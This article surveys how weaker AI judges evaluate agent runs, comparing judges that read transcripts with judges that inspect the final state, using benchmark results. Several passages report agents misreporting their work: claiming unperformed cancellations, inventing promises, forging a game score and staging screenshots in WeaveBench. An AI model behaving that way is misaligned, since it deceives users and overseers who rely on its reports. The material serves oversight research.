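# Weaker AI judges of agents: reading the transcript or inspecting the final state

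## What a judge of an agent's work can see

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions in a software environment, such as running commands, editing files, clicking buttons or querying databases. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers need to know whether the agent did what the user wanted so that they can compare agents, select good runs as training data, and reward a model during reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Human reviewers can judge this, but they are slow. For some tasks, a programmer can write a small program that tests the outcome. Where neither is practical, developers use another language model, called the judge.

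Suppose a user asks an agent to change the date in a letter and save the document. The agent reports that it has done both, and the log shows the edit followed by a save command. But the command opened a dialog box that nobody clicked, so the file on disk still has the old date. A judge that reads only the log has good reason to pass this run, but even a weak judge that opens the file will see the old date and fail it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking agents that operate computers, describes how a run can look successful when an edit is unsaved or an operation has failed without a visible warning. The practical question is how far access to the final state can make up for a weaker judge, and what resources that access takes.

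### Terms and notation

The *task* T is the instruction, and the *initial state* E₀ is the environment before the agent starts, including its files and data. A *run* is one attempt by one agent. Each run produces a *transcript* τ, which holds the actions, the tool outputs, the recorded screenshots and any reasoning the agent wrote down. Papers often call it a trajectory. The *final state* E₁ is the state of the files, databases, settings and screen when the agent stops. The symbols are close to those in *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating checking programs for agent tasks.

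The judge's verdict ŷ is pass or fail, though some judges may also abstain. A *transcript-reading judge* computes it from the instruction and the record alone:

ŷ = J(T, τ)

An *inspecting judge* can gather more. It chooses a check c₁, such as opening a file, and gets back a result r₁ = c₁(E₁). That result helps it choose c₂, and so on, until it stops after k checks and decides:

ŷ = J(T, τ, r₁, …, rₖ)

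*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this loop. It also points out that, under the first formula, the judge cannot use evidence missing from the supplied material unless it already knows that evidence. If the contents of the saved letter aren't in the log, even a stronger model reading the log has to guess them.

The transcript can mislead because it is incomplete. It includes only the observations the agent made, so if the agent never reopened the letter, there is no observation of the saved text. The agent also wrote part of the transcript, and what it wrote may be false. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes "the booking is canceled" without cancelling anything, which a judge can detect only by checking the database. The final state can also be insufficient if the judge lacks E₀. In one test in *Widening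 Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026), the agent had deleted documents, and a judge that saw only the final state could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

To score a judge, an experimenter needs a *reference label* y, the verdict to treat as correct. It comes from human reviewers or from a *checker*, a program that tests the final state and returns pass or fail. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems) with live environments include checkers. Both sources can be wrong, so some of a judge's measured mistakes are errors in the labels. Zhang and colleagues describe a screening of 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which 93 developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions. The cleaned-up version drew its 500 tasks from those that passed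 the screening, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

### Levels of access

Judges differ in how much of τ and E₁ they can reach. The table follows the unsaved letter through six levels.

| Level of access | What the judge has | What it finds in the case of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply only | The agent's closing message | A claim that the letter is saved |
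| Transcript | Actions, tool outputs, recorded screenshots and reasoning, in whole or in part | The claim and the save command; the dialog box, if a screenshot caught it |
| Transcript with record tools | The same record, with tools to search it and enlarge single screenshots | The same evidence, with a better chance of noticing the dialog box |
| Recorded final screenshot | The last picture taken during the run | Probably the new date, in a window that is still open |
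| Read-only queries of the final state | Files, database rows, settings, a fresh screenshot | The old date, in the file on disk |
| Free interaction | The live environment, to click, type and run code in | The old date, and whatever appears on reopening the letter |

A judge can assess a chatbot's essay from the final reply alone, because the reply is the whole product, but an agent's final reply is only a claim about a product that exists elsewhere. Transcripts vary in how much detail they record. *MobileJudgeBench*, the dataset behind *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), includes a screenshot, the action, the interface tree (a text description of the on-screen elements) and the agent's reasoning for every step of 931 runs on Android phones.

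Record tools become attractive when transcripts get long. The median item in the benchmark from *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) has 121 steps. Its "direct" judges receive the record, up to 300 screenshots, in one request, while its "agentic" judges use tool calls to open screenshots selectively. The word "agentic" is misleading here, because none of those tools reach the environment where the work happened. The term "agent-as-a-judge", as You and colleagues use it, is broader still and includes panels of models that criticise one another's verdicts. It is safer to check which files, screens or databases a judge could open after the run ended than to rely on the label.

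Sun and colleagues distinguish recorded screenshots, which are part of the transcript, from fresh ones, which come from the environment. The two may look identical, but the judge cannot change the moment or view that a recorded one shows. Some datasets store the screen as it was before each action, so the last picture may miss the effect of the last action. One published judge for OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer use, is a borderline case because it reads a caption of the final screen. Setia and colleagues therefore describe it as not strictly blind to the state. Even a fresh screenshot can show the new date in an open window while the disk holds the old one, and then the judge has to read the file.

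Giving a judge read-only access takes some engineering. For Android, Sun and colleagues give their judge seventeen commands for reading files, databases, settings and the screen. The software around the judge accepts only commands on a fixed list, rejects arguments that could insert other instructions, and compares a fingerprint of the stored data before and after the inspection. A judge can also inspect the final state without seeing the transcript. In *StateAct* (2026), a system for long computer tasks, the final check starts from only the task's wording and the machine. It has no access to the agent's messages or plan, so the agent's account of its work cannot influence the result.

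With free interaction, the judge can act as a user would, by reopening the letter, pressing the button or starting the program. Another paper with the same short name, *VeriCUA* (2026), subtitled *Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, splits this work between two models. The judge reads the action history and the most recent screenshots. If it needs more evidence, it sends a list of checks to a probe, which operates the live environment and reports back. Each new probe starts from the state the previous one left. Checking can therefore change the evidence, and a careless check can damage it. Running the agent's code also belongs at this level, because a program may write files or alter a database. One remedy is to save a snapshot, as Sun and colleagues do with the Android device at the end of each run, so that every later inspection can start from the same state.

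### Two senses of "weaker"

The judge is often a less capable model than the agent, usually to save money. A training pipeline may need a verdict on every run, and each verdict may involve hundreds of screenshots or dozens of queries. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested only two models as tool-using judges, one of them GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort, because of budget constraints. When Setia and colleagues ran tests on OS-Harm, the same inspecting set-up cost about 51 cents a run with GPT-4.1 and less than 4 cents with a DeepSeek model. Smaller models are usually faster too, but a cheaper model can be slower. The DeepSeek judge averaged 148 seconds a run, compared with 91 for GPT-4.1.

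Spending more on a judge does not always solve the problem. When the agent is its developer's most capable model, every other model available as a judge is weaker, and the human overseers may be too. AI safety researchers have long asked how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors. One possible answer is to provide evidence that even a judge of modest ability can verify for itself.

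A "weaker" judge can be weaker than the agent or weaker than another judge, and experiments often test only one of these. In the live tests of Sun and colleagues, the agents and the judge all run on Gemini 3 Flash, so the judge is no weaker than the agents. It is weaker than the Gemini 3.1 Pro judge that the same researchers use when they repeat tests. In *AgentHorizon*, human annotators made all the recordings, so there is no agent to compare the judge with. Being weaker than the agent affects whether the judge can follow the agent's actions or recognize when those actions are misleading. The share of the gap closed compares two judges, dividing the weaker judge's gain from access by the stronger judge's lead before access.

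### Measuring a judge

A judge can go wrong by *false acceptance*, passing a failed run, or by *false rejection*, failing a successful one. The usual measures combine these errors differently:

- Precision is the share of passed runs that really succeeded.
- Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
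- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the judge's accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs.

Lù and colleagues give enough detail to calculate all four for two of their judges. The harder part of their benchmark has 227 successes and 301 failures. They made each failure by pairing a recording with the instruction for a closely related task. The counts below are calculated from their percentages. Lù and colleagues treat a missing or malformed verdict as an error, so the error rows may include a few of these.

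| | GPT-5.5 with record tools | Qwen 3.6 27B, direct |
|---|---|---|
| Successes passed | 163 | 213 |
| Successes failed (false rejection) | 64 | 14 |
| Failures passed (false acceptance) | 30 | 116 |
| Failures failed | 271 | 185 |
| Precision | 84.5% | 64.7% |
| Recall | 71.8% | 93.8% |
| F1 | 77.6% | 76.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.9% | 77.6% |

The judges' F1 scores differ by one point, but the Qwen judge passed almost four times as many failures, and more than a third of the runs it passed were failures. That would matter a great deal to someone collecting training examples, though someone who mainly wants to avoid throwing away good work might prefer Qwen.

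F1 ignores correctly rejected failures, which inflates the scores of lenient judges. If a fraction π of runs succeeded, a judge that passes every run scores an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), a baseline that Setia and colleagues print beside their results. Here π is 0.43, so the baseline is about 60%. On balanced accuracy, the same judge scores 50%, as does one that fails every run.

Differences in how papers define recall and count abstentions can make their results hard to compare. Setia and colleagues look for harm, so their recall is the share of *harmful* runs caught, whereas in most work on task completion it is the share of *successful* runs passed. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, Sun and colleagues' judge decided 82% of runs and was right on 95.1% of those. Its accuracy over all runs was 90.5% when every abstention was counted as a fail.

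### The first agent-as-a-judge

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), from Meta AI and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, introduced the inspecting judge under that name. It also introduced DevAI, a set of 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements, such as that a program save its recognition accuracy in a named file. Three coding agents (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands), all running on GPT-4o, attempted every task. Three experts from among the paper's authors marked each requirement. Pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, and the three then argued until they reached a consensus, which became the reference label. The judge had modules that map the project's files, find the ones a requirement refers to, read them, retrieve passages from the transcript, and decide. It had no module for running the agent's code, so its access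 was read-only.

When judging OpenHands without transcripts, the inspecting judge agreed with the consensus on 90.4% of requirements and a plain language-model judge on 60.4%. A judge that always answered "not met" would have scored about 57%, because OpenHands had met only 42.9% of the requirements. For MetaGPT, the plain judge reached 84.2%, close to the inspecting judge's 88.5%, but MetaGPT met so few requirements that always answering "not met" would have scored about 78%. Reporting balanced accuracy would have made the plain judge's weakness clear for both agents.

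Zhuge and colleagues also added the judge's modules one at a time for OpenHands. Agreement was 65.0% with the deciding module alone, 76.0% with the map of the project, 82.2% once the judge could read files, and 90.4% once it could locate the relevant ones. About 8 points of the gain therefore came from finding files the judge could already open. Adding passages from the transcript then made no improvement on OpenHands (90.2%), but raised agreement on GPT-Pilot from 83.9% to 86.6%. The plain judge cost nearly as much to run ($29.63 against $30.58), which Zhuge and colleagues attribute to its inability to select what to read. The 30-point difference between the two judges therefore combines the effect of having access to files with the effect of being able to find the relevant ones.

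## Deciding which evidence the verdict needs

Most instructions contain several requirements, and one kind of evidence rarely settles all of them. Before choosing a judge's tools, it helps to list the requirements and decide what observation would show that a run met or broke each one. The benchmark *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits 300 workplace, multimedia and consultation tasks into 2,159 items to check, about seven per task. The evidence for each item is the transcript, logs kept by the services the agent used, or a snapshot of the environment after the run. A program checks the objective items, such as the contents of a file, and a language model judges the open-ended ones, such as the quality of a text.

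### Matching requirements to evidence

Requirements fall into four groups:

- **Results that persist**, such as a file in a folder. The final state settles these.
- **Side effects**, meaning changes the user did not ask for. These need a comparison of the state before and after the run.
- **Rules about how the agent works**, such as checking a customer's identity before paying a refund. The transcript settles these.
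- **Claims in the answer.** The transcript shows whether the agent consulted a source, and the source itself shows whether the claim is true.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move September's invoices to the archive and record their total in euros in the accounts database. The agent must calculate the total from the invoices, not a draft summary, use the central bank's exchange rate for 30 September, and report that rate. It must not email anyone.

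| Requirement | Group | Evidence that settles it | A failure the judge could otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every September invoice is in the archive | Persisting result | The list of invoices before the run, and the archived files | The log shows twelve moves, but one file arrived empty |
| The database holds the right total | Persisting result | The stored row, checked against the invoices | The log shows an update that the database never saved |
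| Nothing else changed | Side effect | Files and database rows before and after | The new row is right, but the agent overwrote August's |
| No email went out | Side effect | The mail server's log, with the transcript as a second source | The agent sent an email and deleted the copy |
| The total comes from the invoices | Rule about the work | The transcript | The agent copied the draft figure, which happened to be right |
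| The reported exchange rate is correct | Claim in the answer | The transcript and the central bank's published rates | The agent guessed a plausible rate |

The first row needs the initial state too, because an archive still looks complete if the agent deleted one of the invoices.

The email is harder because sending it is an event that may leave no trace in the final state. The transcript usually includes the command that sent it, but if the agent ran a script that sends mail, the transcript may contain only the script's name. A mail server's log is better evidence, provided the agent can't edit it. Both *Claw-Eval* and *ClawTrack* (2026), another benchmark for agents, check service logs for forbidden actions. Ye and colleagues wrote 125 rules against such actions, and a single match sets the score for the whole run to zero. A plain language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations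 that their full grading system found. This figure leaves out any violations that both missed, because the full system's findings served as the reference.

"Nothing else changed" is the most open-ended requirement in the table. The instruction doesn't indicate where an unwanted change might be, and judges in *AgentHorizon* had low recall on side effects. Comparing snapshots from before and after the run replaces the search with a list of differences. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, since many programs write temporary files and update logs in normal use.

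### A lower bound on the error of any judge

When the deciding evidence is missing from a judge's input, the resulting errors have a simple lower bound, however capable the judge is.

Suppose a fraction q of all runs give the judge the same input whether they succeeded or failed, and a share p of those runs succeeded. The judge cannot separate the successes from the failures, so it passes both with the same probability, a. It is wrong when it passes a failure or fails a success. Its error rate within this group is

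a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

This is a straight line in a, so its minimum is at one end. Passing every run (a = 1) gives an error rate of 1 − p, and failing every run (a = 0) gives p. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on any other run, its error rate over all runs is at least

q × min(p, 1 − p)

Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 runs of the invoice task, the transcript ends with the same message from the database accepting the update. The database saved the total in 240 of these runs and lost it in the other 60 because the connection closed too early. Here q = 0.3 and p = 0.8, so the bound is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 60 wrong verdicts. A judge that passes all 300 runs reaches this bound, while one that fails them all makes 240 errors. Passing a random 80%, to match the true success rate, would give 96 errors on average.

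The 60 errors are all false acceptances. If the other 700 runs contain 350 failures, there are 410 failures in total, and the best possible transcript-reading judge passes 15% of them despite being 94% accurate. Using a stronger model, or taking a vote over five answers from the same model, doesn't raise the 94% limit. Querying the database row once distinguishes the 240 successes from the 60 failures, so even a weak judge can then get all 300 right. The judge could also abstain on these 300 runs, which avoids the errors but leaves 30% of all runs without a verdict.

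Real transcripts are rarely exactly the same, and a stronger judge may notice a clue, such as an unusual delay, that a weaker one misses. If a clue splits the ambiguous runs into groups with different success rates, the bound becomes the sum of q × min(p, 1 − p) over those groups. A stronger judge can therefore help when the transcript contains some information about the outcome.

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) studied the related question of where in a run a failure began. They made pairs of runs with the fault at different points, then hid fields until the two records matched byte for byte. No judge can name the right origin in more than half of such cases on average, so it should abstain. Prompts that told models to check whether the evidence was sufficient reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points in three of the five models tested. The other two still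 answered every time.

The same experiments show that a record can be enough to determine whether a run failed but not where the failure began. With only basic metadata about each step, the models scored an F1 of at least 99.5% at detecting whether a run had failed, but they identified the step where the failure began in at most 0.5% of cases.

### Faults that leave the result intact

The same bound applies to a judge that sees only the final state. A customer-service agent might refund the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible. The account then looks the same as after a correct run, and only the transcript shows that the check was missing.

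*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested whether language-model judges detect faults like this. It uses a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure for refunds. A fixed script that handles each request correctly produced 100 clean runs. A second program changes one step of a clean run and replays it, so every faulty run has a clean "parent". Adding 50 faulty runs for each of six faults brings the set to 400 runs, whose labels are known without human review.

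The main judge was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, small by current standards. In one set-up it received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and in the other it received the full transcript with an instruction to check each step. No judge received the final state, but the study's design implies that a perfect check of the refund or escalation would catch the 125 faults that led to a wrong outcome and miss the 175 that did not.

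In this experiment, recall is the share of *faulty* runs that the judge flagged. The number in brackets is the paired discrimination, explained below.

| Fault | Outcome | Reply | Recall, reply only | Recall, full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | Correct | Unchanged | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requested the policy for an invented product code | Correct | Unchanged | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
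| Paid a refund without the eligibility check | Correct in half the runs | Unchanged | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | Wrong | Unchanged | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stopped before acting | Wrong | Changed | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Correct | Changed | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |
| *Clean runs wrongly flagged* | | | *33%* | *0%* |

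For the first four faults, the reply is identical to the one in the clean parent, so a judge that reads only the reply cannot detect them. It still flagged up to 76% of the runs, because it often flagged replies about refunds whether or not anything was wrong. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds and 10 of 17 reduced ones, but none of the 50 cases in which the agent had correctly escalated an expired, non-refundable or misattributed order. An unauthorised refund can only occur where a refund is due, so that fault always occurred in runs whose replies the judge tended to flag anyway.

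*Paired discrimination* removes this effect. It is the share of faulty runs the judge flags minus the share of their clean parents it flags. A score of 1 means the judge flagged every faulty run and no parent, and 0 means it flagged both equally often. Over a set of pairs, balanced accuracy equals (1 + paired discrimination) / 2, so a score of 0 corresponds to 50%. The pairing matters because the judge's false-alarm rate varies between situations. Subtracting its overall false-alarm rate of 33% from its 76% recall on unauthorised refunds would give 43 points of apparent skill, but its paired discrimination on those refunds was zero.

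The problem with recall is even clearer with a weaker model. Llama 3.1 8B, given the full transcript, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99% and its F1 score, with faulty runs as the positive class, was 85%, but its paired discrimination was −0.01.

The two set-ups differed in their instructions as well as their inputs, so Mohammadi reran the 14-billion-parameter model with every combination of input and instruction, this time with a clean parent for all 300 faulty runs.

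| Input | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Full transcript | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Full transcript | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

Most of the gain on faults that leave the reply unchanged comes from access to the transcript, and the rest comes from the instruction to check each step. When judges had that same instruction, the transcript made no measurable difference on faults that change the reply.

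The invented promises show that a judge can have the evidence it needs and still miss an error. In one run, the agent ended its reply by claiming to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the transcript. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In the original test, the judge caught one of the four invented sentences, about a voucher, every time, but caught the other three once in 42 runs. Asking the judge separately to check each claim in the reply might work better, but Mohammadi did not test this.

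The perfect scores also come from artificial faults, each confined to a single step. When the same Qwen model acted as the agent in 60 further runs, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty ones, all of which had stopped too early. The transcript-reading judge flagged 6 of these 13 and 4 of the other 47, while the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. The transcript's large advantage did not appear in these runs, although the numbers are small and the checker cannot detect two of the six faults. One likely reason is that stopping early changes the reply, so the reply-only judge could see evidence of the fault.

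### Answers without a source

If an agent only produces an answer, the final state may contain nothing to inspect. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case from a simulated company with 22,530 recorded events. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether anyone had created, on a certain date, a page involving an employee called Jamie in Confluence, the company's internal wiki. The page existed, but the agent never opened it. It replied that there was no such page and cited a meeting and a different page in support.

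Two language models then graded the reply: Kimi-K2.6 gave it 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 gave it 0.85. Kimi even credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity for that day. *GroundEval*'s own scoring program compared the answer with the event log and gave it 0. It also compared the agent's searches with a list of places the agent should have looked, and gave them 0.273. The combined score was 0.191, with the answer weighted at 30% and the search at 70%.

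The case is weaker evidence against language-model judges than it may seem. Both judges saw only the question and the reply, without the transcript or a reference answer. The answer was also wrong, so anyone who looked for the page in the wiki could have rejected it without knowing what the agent had opened. The case still shows that a capable model can give a high grade to a fluent account of a search when it cannot check whether the search took place.

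A judge needs the transcript when the answer is right but the agent had no valid basis for it. Flynt lists several ways this can happen. For example, an agent may report that no incident review exists after searching only the ticket system, or use a document dated 12 March to answer a question about what someone knew on 5 March. A judge that only compares the answer with the facts would pass both. The agent's answer was wrong in all three of the paper's worked cases, so none of them illustrates this problem.

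A judge faces the same difficulty when it has to confirm that something did not happen. A finding that no email was sent is only as reliable as the list of places the judge checked, so the requirements should include that list.

### Combining the product with the transcript

The judge in *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of evidence. The benchmark's 114 long tasks on a Linux desktop each require the agent to use graphical programs as well as the command line. The judge, GPT-5.5, can open the files the agent produced, view images, run commands and read the transcript.

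The judge splits the specification of each required file into three to eight clauses, keeping exact conditions such as "at least 100 items". It then marks each clause as satisfied, partly satisfied or false, and must quote evidence for the mark. A partly satisfied clause counts half, so a file with four satisfied clauses and one partly satisfied clause scores (4 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9. If the run breaks a clause described as essential in the task, the file can score no more than 0.4.

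The judge also rates the run on eight dimensions, including whether the evidence is authentic and whether the agent used tools correctly. The final score is the average of these eight ratings or the score for the correctness of the files, whichever is lower. A run needs 0.8 to pass, so it fails if its files score below that, even if the average is higher.

Separately, the judge searches the transcript for nine forms of cheating that the researchers had seen in trial runs, such as drawing a fake screenshot or typing in a result that the agent should have measured. The run scores zero if the judge finds one, quotes the offending passage, and is at least 85% confident.

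In one task, the files were not enough to expose a forgery. The agent had to play a word game and report a score computed from the pixels of the accepted words on the screen. Instead, it worked out a plausible range, picked 183 and reported it. Li and colleagues point out that the file would have been identical if the agent had computed 183. Other forgeries can be detected without the transcript, as in another run where the agent submitted one image under two names and comparing the files was enough to show it.

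The researchers scored all the runs again with a judge that saw only the final files and did not look for cheating. GPT-5.5's pass rate as an agent was 53.5% under this judge and 33.3% under the full judge, which also read the transcript. Across four GPT models, the full judge lowered the pass rate by 10.3 to 20.2 points. This drop reflects both reading the transcript and a strict rule that one proven shortcut invalidates the whole run. The researchers checked verdicts against the transcripts by hand, but they report no independent labels for this comparison, so the results do not establish either judge's error rate. The judge was also not weaker than the agents, because it was GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models.

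Whether an unusual method counts as a failure depends on the instruction. One *WeaveBench* task told the agent to rearrange a document using a particular panel in the word processor. The agent edited the underlying file directly and submitted staged screenshots of the panel, and the judge gave it zero. But Li and colleagues, scoring agents on an older benchmark of desktop tasks called OSWorld, told their judge to accept any method that achieved what the user wanted. A rule about method belongs on the list of requirements only if the user, or a policy the agent must follow, imposes it. Otherwise the judge will reject good work for being done in an unexpected way.

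## Building a judge that reads the transcript

A judge that only reads the transcript needs no connection to the environment, so it can grade runs whose phone, website or virtual machine no longer exists. Building one mostly means deciding how to turn the transcript into a prompt. The builder can include every step or a summary, show screens as images or text, vary the number and size of the images, and keep or remove the agent's stated reasoning.

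### The last screenshot or the whole run

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* compares these choices on phone tasks. Its 931 runs come from four agents that attempted 289 tasks in 68 apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four students per run. Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of the labels, and they settled the rest by discussion. The runs split into 492 successes and 439 failures, so a judge that always answered "success" would be right 52.8% of the time.

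The researchers tested six judges, each on five models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6V, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 3 Flash. They adapted five of the judges from earlier benchmarks and wrote the sixth as a simple baseline. The baseline's prompt gives the instruction, then the action and a screenshot for each step in order. If a run has more than 48 screenshots, the prompt includes 48 evenly spaced ones, including the first and last. The judge is told to grade the outcome and ignore how the agent reached it, to accept a task that was complete midway unless a later action undid it, and to give credit for corrected mistakes. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and a short reason.

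The table gives each judge's accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | What it reads | Qwen | GPT-5 mini | Gemini | GLM | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its interface tree | 81.5 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against sub-goals that a model lists | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, interface elements, summary of each step | 84.9 | 82.8 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
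| AndroidArena | Actions and interface elements, as text | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps and scrolls drawn on them | 80.1 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 84.7 |
| Simple baseline | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 85.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 86.0 |

With every model, the baseline beat the judge that saw only the last screen, by 4.2 points with Qwen and 14.4 with GPT-5 mini. Only 12 of the 931 runs have more than 48 screenshots, so the baseline nearly always saw the whole run. These runs are short compared with those the direct judges in *AgentHorizon* have to read.

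The two judges also have different instructions, so the missing screenshots may not explain the whole gap. But the AgentRewardBench judge also sees only one screenshot, and its summary of the steps puts it 3.4 to 8.8 points ahead of the A3 judge. A judge evidently needs some account of the earlier steps, but a written one can work fairly well.

In one run, for example, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another part of the phone's storage. The last screenshot showed that other location, so the judges marked a successful run as a failure. Some of them had the earlier screenshots but still gave too much weight to the last one.

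More elaborate methods didn't reliably help. Choice of method explains 49% of the variance in the table and choice of model 21%, but most of the method's share comes from the two weak A3 judges. Without them, the method explains 11% and the model 49%.

### How many screenshots, and how large

Screenshots take up most of the prompt, so the researchers also varied their number and size while keeping the maximum number of pixels about the same.

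| Maximum number of screenshots | Size of each | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Accuracy, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Original | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 82.3% | 86.6% |

The loss of 3 to 4 points in the last row must come almost entirely from shrinking the screenshots. Hardly any run has more than 48 screenshots, so raising the limit to 192 changed little except their size. Sixteen readable screenshots are enough for runs of this length.

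Just eight evenly spaced screenshots gave 89.6% with GPT-5 mini. Choosing the eight by event instead, favouring moments when the agent typed something or switched apps, gave 89.3%, so evenly spaced screenshots are a reasonable default here. In a much longer run, the judge could still miss a brief error message that appeared between two screenshots.

Adding text to the screenshots made less difference. In a test with three full-size screenshots, Qwen's accuracy stayed between 83.8% and 84.1% whether it also had the interface trees, the agent's reasoning, both, or neither. GPT-5 mini scored 87.1% with screenshots alone, 88.8% with the reasoning added, 86.7% with the trees added, and 89.9% with both. One percentage point is about nine runs, so the smallest of these differences mean little.

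### Text, screenshots and summaries on the web

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) studied judges of web browsing in *AgentRewardBench*. They collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks, and a team of six experts labelled each run for success, side effects and repetitive loops. A second expert relabelled a subset and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases.

The researchers tested 12 judges, including a simplified design of their own that answers all three questions at once. It can take the final page as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements. These are the results on success for some of the judges, with the benchmarks' own checkers for comparison:

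| Judge | Model | How the judge sees the pages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AER | GPT-4o | Final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 69.5% |
| AER | GPT-4o | Written caption of the final screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| NNetNav | Llama 3.3 70B | Summary of the changes between pages | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1% |
| Simplified | Llama 3.3 70B | Final accessibility tree | 67.7% | 79.0% | 72.9% |
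| Simplified | GPT-4o | Final accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% |
| Simplified | GPT-4o mini | Final accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7% |
| Simplified | GPT-4o mini | Final screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8% |
| Benchmarks' checkers | None | Varies by task | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1% |

Replacing the screenshot with a caption made no real difference to the AER judge. NNetNav's judge, which rates a run from a model's descriptions of what changed from each page to the next, did worse. With the same Llama model, it had 15 points less precision than the simplified judge and only 3 points more recall. The two judges have different prompts, so the descriptions may not be the only cause, but they can leave out the detail that decides the verdict.

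The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini the screenshot and the tree together, which made the judge slightly more lenient than the screenshot alone. Precision fell from 64.5% to 62.1%, recall rose from 78.3% to 81.7%, and F1 barely changed, from 70.8% to 70.6%. This was one small model from 2024, and the later phone experiments don't show a consistent loss, with trees changing accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.1 points. Trees are worth including when the judge can't read images, but otherwise add little.

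No language-model judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs that each one passed were failures. The judges in the phone experiments look much better, but precision also depends on the share of runs that succeeded. The simplified judge running on Qwen2.5-VL had a precision of 64.3% on the web runs, and its adapted version had 79.9% on the phone runs. If only a third of the phone runs had succeeded, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 64%.

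The checkers made the opposite mistake and failed 44% of the runs that the experts had counted as successes.

Reading the transcript was a poor way to find side effects. GPT-4o mini's precision in detecting them was at most 7.2%, whichever version of the final page it had, so more than nine in ten of its warnings were false.

### Smaller models on web runs

The simplified judge also ran on GPT-4o, so the web results show the effect of using a smaller model. With the accessibility tree, GPT-4o mini's precision was 8.3 points lower than GPT-4o's, and its recall was 3 points higher. About 38 of every 100 runs it passed were failures, compared with 30 for GPT-4o. With the screenshot, its precision was only 3.6 points lower.

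Another approach is to train a small model solely to judge runs. WebJudge, a method that lists the key points of a web task before judging the run, has a 7-billion-parameter version trained this way, which is small enough to run on every attempt.

### Errors that depend on the model

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* defines the hardest phone runs as those that at least four of the five adapted judges got wrong. With GPT-5 mini, 48 runs qualified, and 30 of them were false rejections. With Qwen, 78 qualified, and 71 were false acceptances. Only 22 runs were on both lists, so changing the model mostly changes which mistakes the judge makes.

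A more careful judge might catch some of these errors from the same transcript. For example, one task required the nearest car park, and the judges accepted a run in which the agent opened a car park from the search results without comparing distances. In other runs, the transcript lacks the evidence. One agent added songs to a playing queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot shows what it contained. The judges failed the run, although the songs were in the queue. To see them, a judge would have to inspect the app.

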